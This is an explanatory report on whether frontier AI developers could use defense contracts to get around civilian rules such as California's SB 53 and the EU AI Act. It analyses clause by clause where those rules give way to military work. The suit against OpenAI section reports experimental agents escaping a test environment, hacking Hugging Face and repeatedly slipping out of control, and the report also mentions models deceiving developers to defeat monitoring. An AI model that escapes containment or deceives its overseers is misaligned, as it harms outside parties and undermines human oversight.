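# Defense Contracts as a Way Around Civilian Limits on AI Research

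## How a defense contract could get around a civilian limit

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the research and engineering on AI models, up to training a successor model with little human direction. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement (RSI) when each model builds the next in this way. The companies closest to it are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2025 and 2026, legislators and some of these companies began writing rules to slow risky AI development or make it more visible to the public. Civilian bodies oversee almost all of those rules. Over the same period, four of the five companies signed agreements with the US Department of Defense ("the Pentagon"), which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025. Technology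 rules often don't cover military work. Under a military or intelligence contract, a developer might therefore be able to do work that a civilian rule would otherwise forbid or require it to disclose.

### How far automated research has come

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced on September 6 that the company had built an "automated research intern," a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the coding agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. That ratio counts running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still set the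 research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to step in at least once. OpenAI hopes to have a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

An earlier account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from the materials behind it. Success rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code written by Claude, Anthropic's model, has become the bottleneck inside the company.

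The companies measured and published these internal figures themselves, and outsiders have little to check them against. OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary and warns that the amount of code its teams write, though easy to count, is hard to relate to research progress. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no systematic reporting by the frontier labs on how much of their research they have automated or how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments. It also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding covers only disclosed systems, so it could not include a classified one if one existed.

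### Disclosure laws, company commitments and proposed bans

A civilian limit is any law, regulation, company commitment or proposed rule, overseen by non-military bodies, that restricts AI development or requires its disclosure.

Disclosure laws allow the research but require the developer to report it. California's frontier AI law is the leading American example. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (Whitesides, 2026), a House bill, is more pointed. It concerns the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, tests frontier models before release. NIST's director could not sign such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model AI systems had done, for instance by estimating the share done without human review. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response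 to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. The disclosure requirement would apply only to developers that want a testing agreement. As the bill is worded, it would not cover a model that a company trained for a defense customer and never offered to NIST for testing, even without a national security exemption (a clause that excludes military, defense or intelligence work from a rule).

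Company commitments bind only the company that makes them. The newest are Anthropic's. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. OpenAI paused some training during the summer after a security incident. No outside authority enforces such promises. A developer could escape one by rewriting it and accepting the damage to its reputation, so a defense contract would add an excuse more than a legal permission.

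The strictest limits are proposed bans, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields and restrict systems that could help create it. It would also pause work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system.

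Representative Ro Khanna targets AI self-improvement more directly. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and that the bill carries criminal penalties. Khanna has also called for a treaty with China for the same purpose. He wants to prohibit AI that trains itself without people, and he concedes in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* that nobody can build it yet. If the bill follows that definition, it would probably allow OpenAI's current agents, which work under human direction.

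*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines milder legislation that includes a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes this limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop a more advanced one. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill contains no standing prohibition.

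### No ban is in force

No US federal law in force in December 2026 forbids automated AI research. The Sanders–Casar bills had not left committee in November, according to The Standard and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Amodei's speed limit is only an outline in an essay. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from late 2026, still calls on Congress to act. California's law and the EU AI Act require frontier developers to assess risks, meet safety duties and disclose information, but neither stops a company from using AI to do AI research. It is less certain whether laws elsewhere forbid it.

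Disclosure rules have been enacted, so one can read the text and ask whether contract work escapes it. A ban exists only in drafts and summaries, and a national security exemption could be added to any of them before a vote. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar of their bill, says "no person or entity" could develop superintelligence. The summary lists no military exception, and the bill would punish attempts to "circumvent" the ban as well as plain violations. Whether this language would cover a company working under a government order depends on the bill's definitions. Amodei's proposal would allow exceptions only for safety and alignment testing (alignment being the effort to make a model's aims match those of its developers), according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

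### The claim, and who comes near it

The full claim is that a frontier developer under a civilian limit could move automated AI research into a defense or intelligence contract, keep it out of the civilian regulator's reach, and bring the results back into its commercial products. A weaker claim, which doesn't assume a limit, is only that a contract could keep lawful research out of public view.

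Several published criticisms of the Pentagon agreements come close to this argument without making it. Three of them appear in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow, argues that the labs are much more closely involved in the Pentagon's AI development than outsiders had understood, and she doubts that the limits they say they have placed on military use will hold. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute considers it a conflict of interest for companies to forecast the risks of their own products for the government. Vivian Dong, of the legal group that helped The Intercept obtain the documents, says the public deserves to know what constraints apply to the Pentagon's use of the technology. Dong's point most directly supports the weaker version of the argument. None of the three says that a company has moved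 forbidden research into a contract or plans to.

Some of the companies' public positions suggest that they are not trying to hide research in defense work. OpenAI wants a law that would require it and its competitors to track their progress toward RSI in public, which a company trying to hide that work would be unlikely to request. But OpenAI also says that its voluntary reporting will balance openness against "the need to protect security and proprietary information", and that exception would easily cover a classified project. Anthropic called in June for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. Any such mechanism would have to cover military computing too, since inspectors cannot verify what happens in classified facilities they are not allowed to enter.

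The one measured case of AI research shifting in response to a restriction happened inside a single company and had nothing to do with defense. In August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of processors working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls will naturally be put to other uses. Its researchers were obeying the rule when they switched, so the episode is not evidence of evasion. It does suggest that a limit covering only some work will shift effort toward exempt work, even if nobody tries to cheat.

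### Six conditions

For the full claim to hold, six things must be true together.

1. **The limit does not apply to contract work.** California's law, for example, contains a clause on federal contracts, and how far that clause reaches decides the matter there.
2. **Civilian bodies cannot see the work.** The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records, and the government still blacked out the deliverables it had added to the agreements.
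3. **The contract covers research on AI itself.** The 2025 agreements speak of "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", a phrase that could mean adjusting a product for military users or a good deal more.
4. **Money, chips and cleared staff suffice.** Each 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million; the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers each spend over $7,000 a day on agents, and at that rate the whole sum would supply about 110 people for a year of 250 working days, with nothing left for training a model.
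5. **Results can return to the company's commercial models.** A training method discovered on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet, is of no use to a commercial product until someone has permission to carry it out.
6. **The government wants the work done.** In June 2026 Representative Brad Sherman offered a non-binding text, Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Prints 119–33*, that would have the government and frontier companies research how to control self-replication and goal-setting in AI, which is interest in restraining such systems and not in building them.

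Some of these conditions make others less likely. The administration that would sign the contracts also opposes strict civilian rules. The Standard notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. While that opposition lasts, a federal ban is unlikely, so there is little need for a contract to get around one. The limits most likely to exist while the Pentagon is willing to sign such contracts are state laws, foreign laws and the companies' own promises. The condition on money is also less strict than it looks. If an exemption required only a contract, a company could use its own funds and chips, and a small contract could exempt a large project.

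### Running a model and building one

Deployment means running a finished model for a customer, with whatever setup and support that takes. Development means training a new model, or doing the research that leads to one. Automated AI research is development, while most known military deals are for deployment. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 covers use of its models on classified networks, with company engineers on hand to help government staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. That work is sensitive, but it is still deployment. The number of military AI contracts is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is building successor models under them.

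Deployment and development are not always easy to separate. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, usually counts as part of deployment, but the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would halt it along with training from scratch. The 2025 agreements also let the companies receive test datasets and briefings on military missions "to inform development / release of technologies", so a deployment contract can influence what a developer builds next without funding that work. A coding agent that can do AI research for its maker could also do it for a government customer. If the customer assigned it that task, a contract to run the agent would become a contract for automated AI research. The Intercept describes no such assignment in the documents it obtained, many of which the government had heavily redacted.

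## California's frontier AI law and its clause on federal contracts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, contains a clause on federal contracts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States and notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

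Since SB 53 requires disclosure and bans no research, a defense contract could at most keep lawful work out of the state's sight.

### Who must report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning and for any earlier model the developer builds on, so a company could not stay below the threshold by having its agents improve an existing model in small steps. Most of the bill's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

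Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Two of the required topics bear directly on automated AI research: how the company reviews risk assessments before it uses a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company sets its own standards and may weaken them, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But failing to follow the framework violates the law, so the company's promises are enforceable as long as they stay in the document.

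SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Automated AI research is not one of these behaviors, so it matters under SB 53 only where it makes such an incident more likely.

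A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. For such models, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only agency staff who need the information may see them. So even without a defense contract, the public learns very little about a model that a company uses only for its own research. Developers do not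 have to state in any SB 53 document how much of the research AI systems did. The Whitesides bill would let federal testers ask about this.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers a loss of control, or a theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer to defeat monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

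Finally, SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It also may not sign a contract that prevents them from making these reports. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

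Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the publication and reporting duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is half a percent of the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. A company would be unlikely to take on a defense contract to avoid a fine that small, though it might care more about what a filing would reveal.

### Where the act gives way to federal work

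Section 5(d) of SB 53 sets the act aside where it "strictly conflicts" with what a frontier developer has agreed to in a contract with a federal body. The contract lifts only the duties that conflict with its terms, and the rest of the act still applies to the developer and its model.

The developer also has to be a party to the contract. A company that supplies its model through a larger defense contractor has no agreement with a federal entity for that work, so on a literal reading it could not use the clause. SB 53 doesn't define "contract". The Pentagon's 2025 deals were other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing regulations, but a court would probably count them as contracts because they bind both sides. Section 5(b) would weigh against a generous reading of the exemption, because it requires courts to construe the act liberally in favor of its purposes.

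Several other provisions also make room for federal work, and some, such as the definition of "deploy", apply even when the law does not conflict with a federal contract. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and the definition does not exclude government agencies. But providing a model mainly so that it can be developed or evaluated does not count as deployment. If the Pentagon received a successor model as a prototype for testing, the developer would owe no transparency report, whatever the contract's secrecy terms.

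SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If military staff run a model in a lawful operation, the danger from that operation is outside the act. The case is less clear when a company does the work on the government's behalf. The exclusion covers activity *of* the government and does not mention contractors, so training a model with the company's own staff and computers is most naturally read as the company's activity. A company might still argue that a program the Pentagon ordered, paid for and supervised is federal activity in substance. If a court agreed, the effect could be larger than that of Section 5(d), because the framework, the quarterly summaries and one of the two grounds for whistleblowing all depend on this definition. Injuries from a loss of control would still be reportable, because that category of incident doesn't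 use the term.

Developers may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The redaction rule covers only published documents, not the confidential summaries and incident reports that go to the state.

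The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal rule or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that declares its intent to follow the substitute, and then does so, complies with California's rules even if the federal rule does not require it to send reports to California. A Pentagon reporting rule could qualify, but only after the office had examined and approved it.

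### A secret contract, duty by duty

Suppose a company large enough that every duty in SB 53 applies to it signs a contract with the Pentagon. Under the contract, the company's AI agents will train a successor to its current model on its own computers in California. One term forbids the company from revealing the program's existence, purpose or results to any outsider without written consent. The work is unclassified, so only this term requires secrecy. The model stays inside the company for nine months, and then military staff begin using it every day.

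How the clause affects the invented company depends largely on the word "strictly", which the California Legislature left undefined. Courts deciding whether federal law displaces state law distinguish between cases where nobody could obey both laws and cases where the state law only obstructs a federal purpose. "Strictly conflicts" sounds like the first, narrower test. On a looser reading, a report to the state would conflict with the contract if it undermined the secrecy the contract was meant to protect.

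| Duty under SB 53 | If the company must be unable to obey both | If undermining the secrecy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Survives | Survives, though the company may omit anything that hints at the program |
| Follow the framework when building the secret model | Survives | Survives, except for steps that bring in outsiders |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Survives if the summary can leave the program out of sight | Lapses for this model |
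| Publish a transparency report when military use begins | Lapses if the model's existence is secret; otherwise a redacted report is due | Lapses |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Survives if the report can leave the program out of sight | Lapses |
| Warn an authority of imminent danger within 24 hours | Survives, since the authority can be a federal one | Survives |
| Make no misleading statements about risk | Survives | Survives |
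| Let safety staff report dangers | Survives inside the company and toward federal authorities; lapses toward the state where a report would reveal the program | Same, with more reports to the state cut off |

Whether a developer must still send the quarterly summaries can depend on the contract's wording as well as on SB 53's. The act requires developers to report information about models and their risks, but not to name customers or sources of funds. A company with many unreleased models could tell the state about the risks of one more without mentioning the Pentagon. If the secrecy term protects only the government's involvement, there is no strict conflict. If the term treats the model itself as a secret "result", even a summary that doesn't mention the Pentagon might breach it, in which case the duty would lapse under either reading of SB 53's clause on federal contracts.

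Oddly, Section 5(d) is more likely to excuse a company from filing the confidential summary with a state agency than from publishing the framework. The summary concerns actual models and SB 53 provides no way to redact it, whereas the framework describes general methods and the company can redact it.

Secrecy terms conflict with duties to disclose, but not ordinarily with duties to be careful. If the company's framework promises a risk assessment before extensive internal use of any frontier model, it must assess the secret model too, and nothing in the contract prevents that. A promise to involve outside evaluators is harder to keep, since a contract may allow only government-approved people to access the model. Under the ban on misleading statements, the company can keep silent about the program, but it cannot publicly claim that outsiders evaluate all of its most capable models if the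 contract has kept them away from one.

The word "strictly" gives the state little protection against a contract written with SB 53 in mind. The company and the federal government could agree that the company will file no report about the program under any state AI law, a term that would conflict with the reporting duties under any reading of "strictly." Section 5(d) does not require that the secrecy serve national security, that the government request it, or that a senior official approve it. A judge might refuse to honor a term whose only purpose was to defeat the state's law, but would need grounds from outside section 5(d). In practice, the check on such terms is that a federal official must also sign the contract.

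### Does the clause only repeat federal supremacy?

One could read Section 5(d) as a courtesy with no legal effect. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution already makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law, so California could not have enforced SB 53 against a federal program in a true conflict. The neighboring Section 5(e) gives this reading some support. It provides that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause, so the legislature may have made Section 5(d) redundant too.

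But Section 5(e) also supports the opposite reading. Courts usually try to give each provision its own effect, so if Section 5(e) already covers preemption, Section 5(d) should cover something else. The obvious candidate is contract terms, which are not by themselves federal law. In *Coventry Health Care v. Nevils* (2017), the Supreme Court let the terms of federal employees' health insurance contracts override state law because Congress had passed a statute giving them that effect. Section 5(d) requires only an agreement between the Pentagon and the company, not such a statute.

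Section 5(d) matters most for unclassified work. If the hypothetical program were classified, federal law would forbid the company to describe it to state officials without clearance, and preemption would remove the duty to report with or without Section 5(d). If the program were unclassified, only the contract would bar the company from reporting. The company would then probably have to report to California and negotiate a secrecy term that allowed it to, but Section 5(d) may remove that duty.

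Intergovernmental immunity, which also comes from the Supremacy Clause, bars states from regulating the federal government directly and from discriminating against it or its contractors. It does not give contractors a general exemption from state law, so it does not make California's clause on federal contracts redundant. A company that works for the Pentagon still pays state taxes and follows many ordinary state rules, even when these raise the government's costs.

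*United States v. Washington* (2022) illustrates the rule on discrimination. A Washington State law made it easier for some workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to get compensation for illness by presuming that specified illnesses came from the job. It covered only people who worked for the federal government, directly or through contractors. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down because it singled out the government and its contractors for costs that other employers did not bear. SB 53 avoids this problem because it applies to every developer above its thresholds, whoever its customers are. If California responded to fears about secret military research by requiring extra reports only from Pentagon contractors, that requirement would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

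The other line of cases concerns control over federal operations. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a California law that phased out privately run detention centers, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement relied on to hold people in the state. California argued that it was regulating private companies, not the agency. The court held, by eight votes to three, that the law probably violated the Supremacy Clause because it would have given the state a veto over how the agency carried out detention. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it was judging whether the challenge was likely to succeed.

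SB 53 interferes far less. Requiring a company to send a summary of risks to a state office doesn't stop the Pentagon from hiring that company or limit what the company may build. The federal government could reply that secrecy is part of the operation and that forced disclosure would take away its control over what stays secret. That argument is strong for a classified weapons program but weak for a routine research contract with a standard confidentiality term. So for some contracts, Section 5(d) probably lifts requirements that neither immunity nor preemption would.

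*GEO Group* matters more for limits that states have not yet adopted. A state ban on all automated AI research, including research for the Pentagon, would look much like the detention law. A contractor could challenge the ban under the Constitution even if it had no national security exemption. A state disclosure law is more likely to survive such a challenge, but companies would have more reason to avoid a ban. Congress doesn't face this problem, because intergovernmental immunity restricts only the states.

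### Other state laws

Section 5(d) suspends only duties under "this act". A developer also covered by New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 or California's SB 813 of 2026 would need a similar exemption in each, or an argument under federal law that covers all of them. Without either, obeying a secrecy clause that Section 5(d) accommodates could still breach another law. The company in the example would then have to ask the Pentagon for permission to make the reports that law requires, or persuade a court that federal law forbids them. A single state law without a similar exemption could therefore undo much of Section 5(d)'s benefit, at least for unclassified work.

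### The suit against OpenAI

California has since sued a frontier developer, but chiefly under older law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which hundreds of its experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first by a state over these cyberattacks. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

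International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the same two claims. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and of endangering outsiders by testing them badly. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, which matches the penalties in the Unfair Competition Law rather than those in SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. Courts let plaintiffs show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it breached another statute.

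SB 53 may simply be a poor fit for these events, because it sets thresholds that the older laws do not. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The other categories require catastrophic harm or deception that materially raises catastrophic risk, so OpenAI may not have had to report many of these cases.

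California's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law have no equivalent of Section 5(d), the clause on federal contracts in SB 53. They would still apply if a Pentagon contract lifted a reporting duty under SB 53, and Section 5(c) expressly preserves obligations under other laws. Federal contractors do have a defense against some state claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded manufacturers from liability for design defects in military equipment when the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the manufacturer had warned of dangers it knew about. A developer whose agents broke out of a test environment would struggle to show that the government had specified the faulty containment.

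According to Reuters, Bonta wants a court order to ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. Such an order would reach further into research than anything in SB 53. If a court imposed detailed conditions on work that a company was doing for the Pentagon, the federal government might object on the grounds that succeeded in *GEO Group*. This is speculative for now, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

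A private suit also relies on SB 53. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Private plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law lets them seek an injunction.

The dispute that most directly concerned SB 53 began in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, contrary to its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) wrote that the case might become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, whereas a company relying on Section 5(d) would argue that the duty did not apply.

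A developer could also rely on Section 5(d) without telling anyone. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the redaction as far as it can, and one that follows a federal substitute for incident reports must notify the Office of Emergency Services. Section 5(d) has no similar requirement. A developer can decide for itself that a filing would breach its contract and not submit it, so the lack of a public dispute over the clause would not show that nobody has used it.

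The attorney general could investigate, but the OpenAI case suggests that this might be slow. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Bonta's office knew which attack to ask about because Hugging Face had discovered it. If a developer didn't submit a summary about a secret model, there would be no outside victim to report the omission.

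## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whereas Section 5(d) of SB 53 depends on the terms of a federal contract. A contract with a defense ministry helps to prove such a purpose, but it is not enough if the system also has civilian uses. The act matters to American developers because it covers any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it is based.

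### What Article 2(3) excludes

The first part of Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The second part, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems from the act "where and in so far" as someone markets, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the exclusion also covers systems whose output people in the EU use only for those purposes.

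The words "in so far" mean that the act can cover a system when a police force uses it but not when an army does. The exclusion applies to any type of organization, so a private contractor can rely on it just as a ministry can. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency, a use to which the act does not apply.

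Recital 24, part of the act's preamble, explains the reasons for the exclusion in Article 2(3) and helps courts interpret it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and international law is the better framework for military AI. The treaty argument concerns European governments, but Article 2(3) doesn't specify whose military it means, so work for the Pentagon fits the article's wording better than its rationale.

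The main limit on the exclusion is that it covers only systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a company sells a system for both national security and law enforcement, the whole product has to comply with the act. If an army's system is later used for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily, the act applies to that use. Whoever uses the system this way must make sure it complies, and this may be a police force or relief agency that had no part in building it. The military can still use the same system for its own purposes without following the act.

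This wording is an obstacle to the last step of the full claim. A developer could run AI research agents under a defense contract and argue that they serve only defense, but it can't argue this about the resulting system once it sells that system to civilian customers in Europe. The wording dates from 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains amendments to Article 2 from July 2026, starting with the paragraph on high-risk products, so a developer relying on the exclusion should check the consolidated text.

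### Systems and models

Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while the duties that matter most to frontier developers apply to general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot. The European Commission's help desk for the act explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

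The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the rules for models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the military exclusion does not cover models, these duties could still apply even where the exclusion covers the system that a ministry uses.

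Read literally, the military and national security exclusion covers only AI systems, so the Act's obligations for general-purpose models still apply. Article 2(1) lists systems and general-purpose models separately, and the two research exclusions expressly cover both. The legislators evidently knew how to exclude models when they wanted to. The EU Court of Justice also interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly.

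The exclusion could also be read to cover models, given its purpose. An army always uses a model inside some system, and it would be strange to exempt the system from the act while a civilian office in Brussels inspected the model. The first part of Article 2(3), on the member states' powers, also isn't limited to systems. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and sells that system. If the act doesn't apply to the system, selling it arguably shouldn't trigger the rules for the model.

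The Commission has not chosen between these readings in either set of guidelines. Its guidelines on general-purpose models never mention military, defense or national security uses. Its guidelines on prohibited practices repeat the act's wording, which uses "AI systems" in the military exclusion and "AI systems or AI models" in the research exclusion. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

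The literal reading fits the text better, but a court would probably be sympathetic to the broader one when the customer is a member state's own military. The difference matters mainly for a model that a company supplies in the EU only to defense customers. If the company also sells the model to civilians, the Act's rules on models apply under both readings. If it supplies the model only to the Pentagon in the United States, it has not put the model on the EU market.

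### Research before release

The Act's two research exclusions may protect automated AI research better than the military exclusion does, and neither requires a defense contract. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on systems or models before the developer places them on the market or puts them into service, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

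The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training. A company that expects its model to pass the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends. This seems to conflict with a broad reading of Article 2(8), which excludes research and development on models before they are placed on the market. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the exclusion covers models that might never reach the market, while the early duties apply to models that the company means to sell.

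It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that a developer never releases but uses to write most of the code for its next commercial model. The company could call this research, but product development may not count as "scientific" research, and even if it does, research may not be the model's "sole purpose". The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe might meet that description. This is an inference, because the guidelines don't discuss AI systems that do AI research.

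### A military model that comes to Europe

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations solely for the Pentagon, on computers in the United States. A year later, the developer decides to sell a version to European businesses.

| Moment | What the developer must do under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Training and military use in the United States, with no plan to sell in the EU | Nothing |
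| Decision to sell a version in the EU | Notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most; start assessing and reducing systemic risks |
| Before the first sale | Appoint a representative in the EU; document how it trained and tested the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| After the first sale | Keep the documents current; continue the work on risk and security; report serious incidents; answer the Commission's requests for information |

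The developer in the first row has no obligations, however Article 2(3) is interpreted, because it has supplied nothing in the EU. The deadline for notifying the Commission in the second row is less certain. The Commission expects notice of models that a company trains "with a view to" placing them on the market, but its guidelines don't address a company that decides to sell a model only after training it. The most natural application of the rule seems to be that the company must give notice within two weeks of that decision. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

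The sale also makes the earlier military training relevant to the regulator. When the same company develops a model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, dating from the original pre-training run. The developer's documents would therefore have to describe training done inside a secret program. The Commission promises to keep the information it receives confidential, but its guidelines include no exception for a foreign government's secrets. The developer would need the Pentagon's permission to disclose the information or have to train a separate model for Europe.

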